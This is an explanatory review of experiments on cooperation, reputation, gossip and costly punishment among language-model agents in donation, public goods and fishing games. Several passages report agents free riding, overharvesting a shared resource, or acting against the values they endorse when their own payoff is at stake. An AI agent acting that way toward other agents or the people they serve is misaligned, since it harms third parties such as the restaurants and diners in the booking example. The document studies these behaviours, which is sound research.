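# Judgment, gossip and costly punishment among language-model agents

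## The games, and how people enforce cooperation in them

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers also use the models as players, called agents, in games that economists and biologists use to study cooperation. In these games, a player gives up something to help others, and a player who leaves the helping to others ends up with more. Human groups deal with this partly by judging how members behave, sharing those judgments, and avoiding people with bad reputations. People sometimes also give up their own money to make an offender lose more. Since 2024, several teams have tested whether language-model agents do the same, and whether this helps sustain cooperation.

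The practical worry is that such agents will soon act for people and companies, and will deal with each other as they do. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) gives the example of an agent told to book a restaurant. It might make many reservations and cancel most of them at the last minute, which suits its user but harms the restaurants and other diners. Most safety tests at the time involved one model answering one person, and would miss this problem.

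### What an agent is in these experiments

An agent in these games is just a language model that a program calls repeatedly. Each round, the program sends the model a text containing the rules of the game, a record of what has happened so far and a request for a move. The program then extracts the move from the model's reply and calculates everyone's payoff. Nothing carries over between calls except what the program puts into the next text, so the experimenter decides what information each agent has about the other players.

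Experimenters differ in how much they tell agents about each other. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted a human experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. They gave each agent its own moves, reasons and results from the last five rounds, together with anonymous data on everybody else. They shuffled the labels every round, so no agent could follow another's record over time. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, by contrast, agents first write themselves a strategy, and an agent deciding on a gift then sees the other player's name and resources, and some information about how that player has behaved.

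The instructions also differ. Vallinder and Hughes tell each agent that its goal is to end with as many units as possible, and that the best-performing half of the group will survive into the next generation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues state no goal. An agent that keeps everything for itself under Vallinder and Hughes's instructions is, in a sense, doing what it was told, so the same behaviour is stronger evidence about the model when no goal is stated. In most of the groups, every member is a copy of the same model, so a result for GPT-4o normally comes from GPT-4o playing against itself.

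### Three games in which free riding pays

The donation game, also called the donor game, is the simplest of these games. Each round pairs the players at random and makes one player in each pair the donor. The donor can pay a cost *c* to give the recipient a larger benefit *b*, or do nothing. In Vallinder and Hughes's version, everyone starts with 10 units, the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up, and players alternate between the two roles. Suppose everyone gives 5 units when it is their turn. After one round in each role, a player has lost 5 and gained 10, and so holds 15. A player who keeps everything while the others give holds 20. If nobody gives, everyone stays at 10. Each player therefore does best by keeping everything, but if they all do this, they end up poorer than if they had all given. A player who takes the benefits and gives little or nothing is called a free rider.

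The recipient cannot repay the donor, because in this version no two players ever meet twice. Indirect reciprocity, which means helping those who are known to have helped others, can still make giving worthwhile. In the simplest model, each player has an image score that rises with every gift and falls with every refusal, and donors help only those whose score is high enough. A player who refuses to give saves *c*, but a later donor who knows about the refusal will withhold help worth *b*. If donors know a recipient's score with probability *q*, free riding leaves a player worse off than giving once *qb* is greater than *c*. If *b* is twice *c*, donors have to know the recipient's score more than half the time. In large groups, or groups where few members have contact with each other, they may well not know it unless somebody tells them.

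In the public goods game the whole group acts at once. Each of *n* players receives *y* tokens and puts some number *g* of them into a common pool, and every token in the pool pays *a* tokens to each player, whoever put it there. A player's payoff is therefore

payoff = *y* − *g* + *a* × (all contributions together), where *a* < 1 < *na*.

The condition on *a* creates the dilemma, because a token in the pool returns less than one token to its giver but more than one to the group as a whole. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) used groups of four, gave each player 20 tokens and set *a* = 0.4. If all four give everything, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one gives nothing, that player keeps 20 tokens and gets 24 from the pool, for a total of 44, while the other three earn 24 each. If nobody gives, everyone keeps 20.

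In the commons game, players take from a shared resource instead of paying into one. Most work with language models builds on GovSim, a version introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double each month, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently.

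If each of the five agents catches 10 tons, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, so the group can continue indefinitely. If one agent takes 30 tons while the others take 10 each, only 30 tons remain, and they grow to 60. To bring the lake back to 100, the group can then take no more than 10 tons in the second month, or 2 each. Over the two months, the greedy agent catches 32 tons instead of 20, while the other four catch 12 each. The group as a whole catches 20 tons less than it would have if everyone had taken 10 tons each month.

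Unlike the other two games, this one can also ruin the free rider, because an agent that empties the lake has nothing to catch next month. Failure may therefore come from poor foresight as much as from greed, and Piatti and colleagues attributed most of the collapses they saw to poor foresight. GPT-4o, the best of the fifteen models they tested in 2024, kept the resource alive for the full twelve months in 53.3% of runs. The figure fell to 33.3% when they added a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit. The other agents could argue with the newcomer, and in some runs they persuaded it, but they had no way to punish it.

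### Judging, telling and paying to punish

Players can respond to a free rider by judging its conduct, gossiping about it or punishing it. Judging requires an assessment rule, which determines whether an observed action makes the actor's reputation good or bad. Gossip here means a message that evaluates an agent's conduct and goes to others who did not see it. In the donation game, a true message raises *q*, the chance that the next donor knows the recipient's reputation. In costly punishment, a player spends some of its own resources to reduce another's.

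Judgment and gossip have no effect on a free rider until somebody acts on them. Often players ostracize the offender, either by refusing to help or deal with it or by removing it from the group. The agents in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), a later version of GovSim, can vote to ostracize. In a donation game, a player that refuses to help also keeps what it would have given. But a refusal looks the same whether the motive is justice or greed, and either way it lowers the refuser's score under plain image scoring. Players who help everyone avoid that loss of reputation, but if they become common, free riders can exploit them again.

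Costly punishment has a different weakness: the punisher alone pays for it, while the other contributors share the benefit. In the public goods game above, one free rider earns 44 tokens and three contributors earn 24 each. Under Fehr and Gächter's rules, each punishment point removes a tenth of the target's earnings, and three points from one punisher cost that punisher 4 tokens. Three points reduce the free rider's earnings to 30.8, a little below the 32 it would have earned by contributing. If it then contributes everything in the next round, each of the other three earns 8 tokens more. After paying for the punishment, the punisher is 4 tokens better off, while the two who did not punish are each 8 better off. If the groups change after every round, the punisher loses the 4 tokens with no return, because the free rider's later contributions benefit a different group.

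Each contributor would like the free rider to be punished, but would like someone else to pay for it. A player who cooperates but leaves the cost of punishing to others is a second-order free rider. Punishment is therefore also a public good, and if everyone waits for someone else to provide it, the first free rider goes unpunished. One answer is to fine those who contribute but do not punish. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* included such fines in some of its games. When individuals do the punishing, though, these fines usually cost extra money, which someone must also be willing to pay.

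### What people do

In theory, cooperation is even harder to sustain when players know which round is the last. A self-interested player in that round has no later rounds to consider, and so neither contributes nor pays to punish. Since everyone can foresee this, good behaviour in the round before brings no future benefit either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Vallinder and Hughes therefore do not tell their agents how many rounds there will be.

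Fehr and Gächter deliberately kept the known ending to see whether people would punish when they could not profit from it. In January and February 1996 they brought 112 students to a laboratory in Zurich, where each played ten rounds with the option to punish and ten without, in one order or the other. Some stayed in the same group of four throughout (the "partners"), and the rest changed groups at random every round (the "strangers"). Players were anonymous, and the screen listed the other members' contributions in random order, so nobody could acquire a reputation. Self-interested players should have contributed nothing in all four conditions. The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were as follows.

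| Groups | Rounds | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | All ten | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers | Last | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners | All ten | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners | Last | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the final round, 82.5% of partners gave all their tokens when they could punish, while 53% of the same people gave nothing when they could not.

The further a player's contribution fell below the average of the others in the group, the more punishment points that player received. Among partners, those who fell short by 14 tokens or more received 6.8 points on average. People who gave more than the average received far fewer points, and part of this was presumably antisocial punishment, which is aimed at those who contribute as much as the punisher or more. Among partners, 89% of those who had given less than their full endowment and received points gave more in the next round,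 by 4.6 tokens on average.

Punishment costs both sides money, so groups that could punish were worse off at first. Partners who could punish began to earn more than partners who couldn't in the fourth round, and were about 20% ahead by the last. Strangers gained only in the final two rounds. These gains came after the threat of punishment had raised cooperation and people had less reason to punish.

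Fehr and Gächter's subjects could not talk about one another. In 2016, Wu, Balliet and Van Lange compared gossip and punishment directly, with 265 American participants recruited online. Participants played four rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, with new partners each round. Everyone had 10 points per round, and the experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the group. Some participants could send up to three notes about their group members to those members' next partners, without giving up any points. Some could assign deduction points, each of which took 1 point from the punisher and 3 from the target. Others had both options, and a control group had neither.

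Participants who could gossip gave an average of 7.4 points a round, compared with 6.4 for those who could not, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). For punishment the figures were 7.2 and 6.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although a gap seemed to be opening in the last two rounds. The results for earnings are much clearer. Over the four rounds, participants earned 64.3 points with the option to gossip and 55.9 without it, but 55.2 with the option to punish and 65.0 without it. Groups that could only punish earned the least, nearly 15 points less than the control group, and adding gossip made up about 13 of those points.

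The participants then played a short trust game without gossip or punishment. In this game, one player sends money to another, who may return some of it. People who had earlier been able to gossip sent more (7.9 points out of 10, against 6.4) and returned a larger share (40% against 32%). Having had the option to punish made no detectable difference.

The result on earnings is probably sound for short games among strangers, but it supports little beyond that. The game had four rounds with changing partners, which is about where punishment looked worst in Zurich as well, and punishment might have done better in a longer game. The notes cost nothing, which is realistic enough for gossip but favors gossip in a comparison of earnings. Some participants also failed to appear or dropped out, and the experimenters filled their places with a fixed strategy.

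A much larger experiment suggests that whether punishment benefits a group depends on the circumstances. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran pairs of games with 7,100 people. The two games in a pair differed only in whether players could punish. The researchers varied thirteen other features across the pairs, including group size (2 to 20), length (1 to 30 rounds) and whether players could chat. They measured a group's net earnings on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 that everybody contributes everything. In the first and broader wave of games, the option to punish raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but lowered net earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. A second wave with new settings found a smaller loss, from 0.72 to 0.68, which could just about be due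 to chance. The effect varied widely around these averages, with punishment raising earnings by as much as 43% in some settings and cutting them by as much as 44% in others.

People are bad at predicting how well punishment will work in a given setting. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to predict the results of the second wave, and none of them beat a fairly simple statistical model. The cost and severity of the punishment, which earlier experimenters had studied at length, hardly improved the model's predictions. Whether the players could talk to each other improved them more than three times as much as any other feature, and punishment worked better when they could. Longer games made punishment more effective only in groups that could chat. Among the language-model experiments, Piatti and colleagues' agents hold a discussion every month, while Guzman Piedrahita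 and colleagues' agents can punish each other but cannot talk.

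## What language models count as good conduct

Gossip helps a group only if its members have a standard for judging what they hear. In the donation game, a refusal to help is hard to judge because it may be free riding or a response to the recipient's own free riding. Four assessment rules recur in work on language models, and each gives the donor a good or bad reputation depending on the donor's action and the recipient's standing.

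| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

Suppose Carl has kept everything for himself in every round, and everyone knows it. Anna, who has a good reputation, becomes his donor and refuses to help. She keeps her good reputation under simple standing and stern judging but loses it under image scoring and shunning. If helping costs the donor 1 unit and gives the recipient 5, Anna saves 1 unit by refusing. But under the last two rules, Ben, who helps only players with good reputations, will then refuse her the 5 units she would have received from him, and his refusal will give him a bad reputation too. Under shunning, Anna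 would have lost her good reputation even if she had helped Carl.

A group that disciplines free riders by refusing to cooperate with them ends up harming the members who refuse. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* calls this the problem of justified defection, and Okada (2020), in *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*, calls it the "scoring dilemma".

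The size of the damage follows from a standard model. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, analyse a large population in which each player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in any round. A reputation lasts until its holder next acts as donor, and on average the holder is a recipient once before then. If everybody helps only recipients in good standing, a good reputation is therefore worth *b*, the benefit of being helped once. Under image scoring, refusing anyone loses the donor that reputation and saves only *c*, the cost of helping. A self-interested donor should then help everyone, including Carl, so his bad reputation does not harm him. Under simple standing, a donor who refuses Carl keeps both *c* and the good reputation, so refusing him is the better choice.

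Under image scoring, even donors who ignore their own interest can spread bad reputations. If they all help good recipients and refuse bad ones, each donor takes on the recipient's reputation, so bad reputations spread as easily as good ones. In Glynatsi and colleagues' equation for reputations, half the population has a bad reputation in the long run if observers mistake good for bad as often as bad for good, however rare the mistakes are.

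### The leading eight

In the 2000s, Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched for rules that avoid these problems. They assumed that reputations are either good or bad and that everyone agrees on them. They found eight combinations of an assessment rule and a way of acting on it, known as the "leading eight", that brought cooperation close to 100% and resisted invasion by any other way of acting.

According to Glynatsi and colleagues, good donors under all eight help good recipients and keep their standing by doing so. Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad. A good donor may refuse a bad recipient without losing standing, and a bad donor can recover by helping a good recipient. Simple standing and stern judging are both among the eight, and the other six also take the donor's own earlier reputation into account. Image scoring and shunning fail because they don't allow a justified refusal.

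People do not clearly follow the theory when they judge a justified refusal, meaning a refusal to help someone with a bad reputation. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, gave people scenarios from daily life and found that they judged such refusals neither good nor bad. *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* reports a later experiment in which participants could use a neutral level between good and bad. Helping raised a donor's reputation by one level and refusing usually lowered it by one, but refusing a bad recipient left it unchanged. Human judgment seems to lie between image scoring and simple standing, so a language model that does not clearly judge a justified refusal good or bad may still be consistent with what people think.

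### Twenty-one models as judges

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, extracted the assessment rules of 21 models available by early 2025. Each prompt described a recipient whom the model had earlier considered good or bad, and a donor who either helped the recipient or did not. The model then had to judge the donor "good" or "bad". The researchers combined five wordings, sixteen names from four world regions and nine versions of the situation, from no context at all to someone needing money to eat. This made 43,200 prompts, or 10,800 for each combination of the donor's action and the recipient's reputation. A model's rule is the share of "good" answers in each of these four combinations.

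Every model except Llama 2 7B, an early small model from Meta, mostly approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. Fifteen of the 21 models also approved of helping bad recipients at least 95% of the time. The models disagreed most about refusing a bad recipient, which is Anna's case. Approval of that refusal ranged from under 1% to over 80%, as these eight models show.

| Model | Helps good | Refuses good | Helps bad | Refuses bad |
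|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0.4% | 95.6% | 13.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 14.5% | 99.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 19.7% | 99.7% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 2.5% | 83.8% | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2.2% | 26.5% | 82.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96.1% | 0% | 46.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 83.5% |

Phi-3.5 Mini follows image scoring almost exactly, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is close to it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fall between image scoring and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B comes near stern judging, while Gemma 2 27B lies between image scoring and shunning. In most model families, newer and larger versions moved from image scoring towards simple standing, but not in Llama or Gemma. The two Claude models differ a good deal, so knowing which company made a model is little help in predicting how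 it will judge a refusal.

The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer, so most of the variation in the percentages comes from differences between the descriptions, not from a model being undecided about each case. When a prompt named a concrete kind of help and spelled out its costs and benefits, models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad person than when the prompt was vague. Changing the gender or apparent region of the names changed the averages by almost 10% at most. On average, the models were more lenient towards a woman who refused a man than towards a man who refused a woman.

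Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often gave no verdict, especially when the donor had refused to help. Their scores for donors who refused are therefore less reliable, because they cover only the cases the models judged, which may not be typical.

### What the verdicts would do to a population

Pires and colleagues built a population model to see what would happen if people adopted these standards. Its 100 simulated people play the donation game and follow one of three strategies: always help, never help, or help only those in good standing. They tend to copy strategies that earn more. Everyone accepts the verdicts of a single language model, which does not play the game. People sometimes misremember a reputation or fail to help when they mean to.

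When the benefit of help was five times its cost and everyone agreed on reputations, people helped in about 96% of encounters under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. The image scoring result fits *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, which earlier described cooperation under that rule as rising and falling in cycles, with defection as likely as cooperation.

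Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts produced the most cooperation of any model's in this setting. GPT-4o's verdicts produced little, even though those involving bad recipients were fairly close to the simple standing norm. It approved of about a fifth of refusals to help good recipients, which let free riders regain good standing too often. Llama 2 7B approved of nearly everyone, and its verdicts sustained no cooperation.

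The ranking changes completely when people form their opinions separately. Suppose Anna thinks Carl is bad and refuses him, while Ben thinks Carl is good. Under stern judging, Ben marks Anna down for refusing a good man. Others may then disagree about Anna, so one disagreement can lead to more. In this setting, Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts led to almost no cooperation, while verdicts close to image scoring, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's, still supported a moderate amount. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so people who disagree about Carl can still agree about Anna.

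A group that wants to use the stricter rules therefore needs a way to get its members to agree in their opinions, such as gossip. In Pires and colleagues' model, gossip means that one person adopts another's opinions, and with enough of it everyone agrees. The model does not include false gossip, or several language models giving different verdicts in the same population.

### Asking for a different standard

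Pires and colleagues also tested four extra instructions, adding them one at a time to the prompts for Gemini 1.5 Pro, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One instruction told the model that its opinion could affect whether others help in future, and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. With this instruction, all four models moved towards image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of refusing to help a bad recipient fell from 70% to 44%, while its approval of helping one rose from 62% to 87%.

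That is the wrong direction if reputations are public, since the population model predicts more cooperation when people can refuse defectors without blame. It makes more sense if reputations are private, but the prompt did not mention this. The language models seem to have interpreted "maximise cooperation" as approving of cooperative acts, without accounting for what happens to defectors who keep receiving help.

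Asking models whether an opinion clearly rewarded cooperation and discouraged non-cooperation also lowered their approval of refusals, by 16 percentage points on average. Other instructions had less predictable effects. When asked to imagine being in the donor's place, Phi-4 excused refusals much more often (84%, up from 53%), but Llama 3.1 8B judged even people who had helped more harshly. When asked to consider what would happen if everyone judged as it did, Llama 3.1 8B called nearly everybody bad, including 98% of those who helped a good recipient. Qwen 2.5 7B's judgments hardly changed under any of the instructions.

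### Groups with one bad member

Someone who contributes to a common pool cannot refuse one particular person, as a donor can, because everyone in the group receives a share. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, worked out what good conduct should be in this case and then asked two newer models to judge it.

The theoretical game is a public goods game with three players, who each either contribute 1 unit or keep it. If the pool doubles and is split equally, three contributors each gain 1 unit, while a lone free rider gains 4/3. To stop free riding, the other two must be able to withhold their contributions when they are playing with a known free rider.

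The researchers searched all 262,144 combinations of assessment rule and strategy in the three-player game. The 128 most successful share a principle that they summarise as "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player should contribute when both partners are good, and a good player should contribute nothing when exactly one partner is bad. What players do when both partners are bad hardly affects stability, because free riders are rare in a cooperative population and two of them seldom end up in the same group.

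Between September and December 2025, Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether individual actions in this game were acceptable. They called the actions X and Y to avoid loaded words such as "defect", and repeated each question 50 times. When given only the basic facts of the game, both models came close to image scoring, generally approving of contributing and disapproving of withholding, whatever the other players' reputations.

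The researchers then tested two prompts that gave background information. One described the leading eight and explained that a good player may justly withhold help from a bad one. The other told the models to look for standards that sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and stated that withholding help can be an acceptable sanction. Both prompts made the models approve more often of withholding help and less often of helping players with bad reputations. The change was largest when both partners were bad. When only one was bad, the models still accepted withholding less than half the time.

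So the information changed the models' verdicts most where they matter least for keeping free riders out. This is a fairly weak test of understanding, because both prompts came close to giving the answer. The models may also have picked up a reasonable objection to "one bad, halt" from their training data, which is that withholding from the pool hurts the innocent third player as much as the guilty one. In the theory this harm is worth accepting because it keeps free riders rare, but a judge who looks at a single round sees only the harm.

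Strict rules can leave a population stuck with almost everyone in bad standing. Wei and colleagues found this risk in 12 of the 128 successful combinations. It can arise when bad players have little opportunity to recover and observers are much more likely to misjudge someone as bad than as good. If the share of good players falls below a certain level, the population ends up in general defection and stays there.

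GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are newer than any model Pires and colleagues tested, come close to image scoring. The prompts are a more likely explanation for this than a reversal of the earlier trend. Wei and colleagues asked about an action in a group and mentioned its cost and shared benefit, whereas Pires and colleagues asked for an opinion of a person who had dealt with one other person. Pires and colleagues also found that models judged refusals more harshly when the prompt spelled out costs and benefits. Nobody has put the same questions to both sets of models.

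### From verdicts to conduct

A model that approves of Anna's refusal might not refuse Carl when it plays the game itself. In the judgment studies, the model has no points to gain or lose and no reputation to protect. Results from other tasks suggest that these things matter. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, a 2026 paper on group favouritism, re-examined an earlier finding that agents favour members of their own group based on a label alone. The effect was large only when agents could not keep points for themselves, and it mostly disappeared when they could.

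In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games in which the moral choice conflicted with their own gain. They often failed to act morally even when the context made the moral issue explicit, particularly if acting morally meant giving something up. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only a weak match between the values that ten models endorsed on a questionnaire and the values behind their choices in written scenarios. The 47 people in the same study showed a similar gap. The scenarios, like the questionnaire, involved no real stakes, so even two sets of written answers can be inconsistent.

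These results are evidence against inferring agents' conduct directly from their verdicts, but reputation may still matter to conduct. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, agents that could keep track of individuals sided with a generous outsider over a stingy member of their own group, which is roughly what indirect reciprocity requires.

In the donation game, refusing a defector is also the profitable choice. An agent that considers Anna's refusal wrong might still refuse Carl to keep its units. An agent applying stern judging would refuse him as well, and so would a free rider. A low rate of giving to defectors is therefore poor evidence of any moral standard. Better evidence would be a clear difference between how much an agent gives to good recipients and how much it gives to bad ones, when both gifts cost the same. Observers who pay to punish are easier to interpret, since they cannot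 be doing it to save money.

In the judgment studies, the model is also told who is bad. In a game, an agent usually has to work this out from past moves or from what others report, unless the experimenter replaces gossip with a simple good-or-bad signal. The agent may not know whether the person Anna refused deserved it, which is the one fact that separates simple standing from image scoring. Without that information, even an agent with a sophisticated standard would have to judge Anna by her action alone.

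Agents' verdicts predict what they will tell each other better than what they will give, because writing a message about another player is itself a judgment and the writer usually gives up little by sending it. If Claude 3.5 Haiku judged players in its messages as it judged those described to it by Pires and colleagues, it would report an agent that refused a known defector as bad about 86% of the time, even if Haiku would have refused the defector too.

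## Public gossip in a donation game

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether public messages about past conduct are enough to make self-interested agents help each other. In their system, ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network), agents play a donation game without costly punishment, and no agent sees what happens between two others. The eight models they tested came out in 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

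### How the messages work

Every meeting in ALIGN has an actor, a witness and an audience. In the donation game, the actor is the donor, who can give up 1 unit so that the recipient gets 5. The recipient is the witness and publishes a message about what the donor did. All the other agents are the audience. They never see the donor's choice, but they can all read the message in a permanent log. When one of them later meets the donor, it can use the log to decide whether to help. No two agents meet twice, so a donor can gain from donating only through the log.

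Each agent has two modules, which are calls to the same language model with different instructions. The gossip module writes the messages, and the action module decides whether to give. Both receive the rules, the agent's own past experiences and the full log. The instructions describe the agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, with the sole goal of maximising its own payoff. They do not tell it to cooperate or to keep track of reputations, but they do remind the donor that the recipient's message will be permanent and visible to all, which could easily lead the model to consider its reputation. The experiment therefore tests whether agents act on a reputation system that has been explained to them, and cannot show whether they would invent one.

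At each move, the agent also reviews its experiences and the log, and writes a short reflection explaining which choice best serves its goal. The program saves these reflections in the agent's memory, so they can influence later decisions.

The witness has to choose one of five tones for its message, listed here from least to most confrontational: praising, neutral, mocking, complaint and criticism. In Zhu and colleagues' examples, the witness merely records who paid what in a neutral message, wonders whether the donor is building up a secret stash in a mocking one, expresses disappointment in a complaint, and warns others not to trust the donor in a criticism.

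Zhu and colleagues describe the harsher tones as verbal punishment that costs nothing. The writer gives up no units by criticizing, and the target loses none until a later donor reads the criticism and refuses to help. That donor saves a unit by refusing, so there is no cost of punishing for second-order free riders to avoid.

### When giving pays

Whether a self-interested agent should care about its reputation depends on how much it values the future. Game theorists express this with a discount factor, γ, meaning that a unit received next round is worth γ units now.

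Suppose that a donor will be the recipient in its next meeting, and that donors refuse anyone whom the log shows to have refused others. Giving costs the donor *c* now and brings it *b* in the next round, which is worth γ*b* now. Refusing costs nothing and brings nothing. One exchange of roles is therefore worth γ*b* − *c*, and giving pays if γ*b* is at least *c*, or in other words if

γ ≥ *c*/*b*.

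Each later exchange is worth γ² times as much as the one before, so the total for an endless game is (γ*b* − *c*)/(1 − γ²), which is positive whenever the first exchange has positive value.

In ALIGN's donation game *c* is 1 and *b* is 5, so the threshold for γ is 0.2. Zhu and colleagues mostly set γ at 0.99, so a donor gives up 1 for a later benefit worth 4.95, a net gain of 3.95. The net gain falls to 1.5 at γ = 0.5, and at γ = 0.1 the donor loses 0.5 by giving. The condition resembles the one for image scoring, *qb* > *c*, where *q* was the chance that the next donor knows the recipient's reputation. In ALIGN γ takes the place of *q*, because everyone can read the log but the donor has to wait for its reward.

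Zhu and colleagues prove four propositions about when self-interested agents can sustain giving as a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no agent could gain at any point in the game by changing its behaviour while the others kept to theirs.

| Length of the game | Who learns what the donor did | Can giving be sustained? |
|---|---|---|
| Known last round | Everyone | No |
| No end | Only the donor and the recipient | No |
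| No end | Everyone, directly | Yes, if γ ≥ *c*/*b* |
| No end | Everyone, from the recipient's message | Yes, if γ ≥ *c*/*b* |

If agents know which round is last, the same backward reasoning as in the public goods game rules out giving. When only the two partners know what happened, no later donor can reward a gift. The "yes" in the last two rows means only that giving is possible. If every donor ignores the log, an agent gains nothing from a good reputation, so never giving is also stable. Theory alone cannot predict whether a group of language models will settle into giving or never giving.

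The last row also depends on honest witnesses. In the proof, a witness earns the same whatever it writes, so it has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth.

The proof also has a gap, which is the scoring dilemma again. Zhu and colleagues assume that donors refuse anyone whom a witness has ever reported for refusing, and that witnesses report every refusal. Anna would then do better to help Carl than to refuse him, so the strategy is not stable as written. Simple standing would fix this, because the log also shows Carl's bad record. The condition on γ would stay the same. The agents in the experiment could read the log this way, but Zhu and colleagues do not separate justified refusals from others in their results.

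### Eight models with and without gossip

Zhu and colleagues ran each version of the game five times for each model, with all nine agents using that model. The table gives the percentage of meetings in which the donor gave. In the first four columns of results, the agents believed that the game had no end. In the last column, they knew that it would stop after 36 rounds, and γ was 0.99.

| Model | No gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, γ = 0.99 | Gossip, γ = 0.5 | Gossip, γ = 0.1 | Gossip, known end |
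|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 90 | 27 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 62 | 50 | 0 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 1 | 24 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 97 | 1 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 65 | 52 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 36 | 4 | 0 |

With γ at 0.99, gossip raised cooperation in all eight models, including six that did not cooperate at all without it. This is strong evidence that agents with these instructions respond to public messages. The last two columns show more clearly whether they respond for the reason the theory proposes, because a self-interested agent should never donate in those conditions.

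DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini behave nearly as the theory predicts, giving when a reputation is worth having and almost never otherwise. In one reflection, with γ at 0.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner put the value of cooperating at about 2 units, which matches the formula. GPT-4o Mini nearly always gives once there is gossip, even when it can only lose by giving, so calculation about the future explains little of its rise from 36% to 99%. LLaMA 4 Maverick's results follow no clear pattern, since it gave less at γ = 0.5 than at γ = 0.1.

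Seven of the models never gave when the game had a known end and no gossip. Zhu and colleagues report 23% for GPT-4o Mini, but this is probably a copying error, because the same row of results appears for a different game in their paper and fits that game's payoffs better.

Zhu and colleagues described the game to the agents as endless but stopped it after 36 meetings, the number of different pairs that nine agents can form. Each agent met each of the others once and was the donor only about four times. The instructions were also contradictory, because nine agents who never meet the same partner twice cannot play forever. An agent that counted the names in the log could have worked out that the end was near. The contradiction may not have mattered much, because cooperative agents took the endless future for granted in their reflections. But with about four decisions per agent, the experiment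 shows only that groups can start to cooperate when they expect a long future. It doesn't show that cooperation would last or that an agent could repair a bad reputation.

The five runs are also weaker evidence than five independent observations would be. Zhu and colleagues, like Pires and colleagues, had the models give their most likely answer each time (a "temperature" of 0), so the runs differed mainly in who met whom. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's perfect cooperation in all five is therefore closer to one observation repeated. For some other models the runs differed widely, with a standard error of 24 percentage points for Qwen3 and 22 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Some groups must have cooperated far more than others, so the averages in the table are a poor guide to what a single group will do.

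Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's low cooperation rate may be partly due to the instructions. In the main tests, these explained how to check whether a strategy is stable by considering whether a single departure from it would increase the agent's payoff. When Zhu and colleagues removed this explanation, the model's cooperation rose from 60% to 91%. In a separate test without reflection, it rose to 98%. Encouraging a small model to reason strategically may give it more opportunities to reason badly. In one reflection, for example, the model argued that it should defect because nobody could reward or punish it later, although the instructions had just described the log.

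For other models the changes went the other way. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 stopped cooperating altogether when reflection was removed, and Kimi-K2 fell from 73% to 46% without the explanation. LLaMA 4 Maverick fell from 94% to 58% without the explanation but reached 100% without reflection. GPT-4o Mini, o4-mini and both DeepSeek versions stayed above 95% in both tests. Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip matters more than either feature, which is right for those four models. For the others, a change in the instructions can matter about as much as the choice of model.

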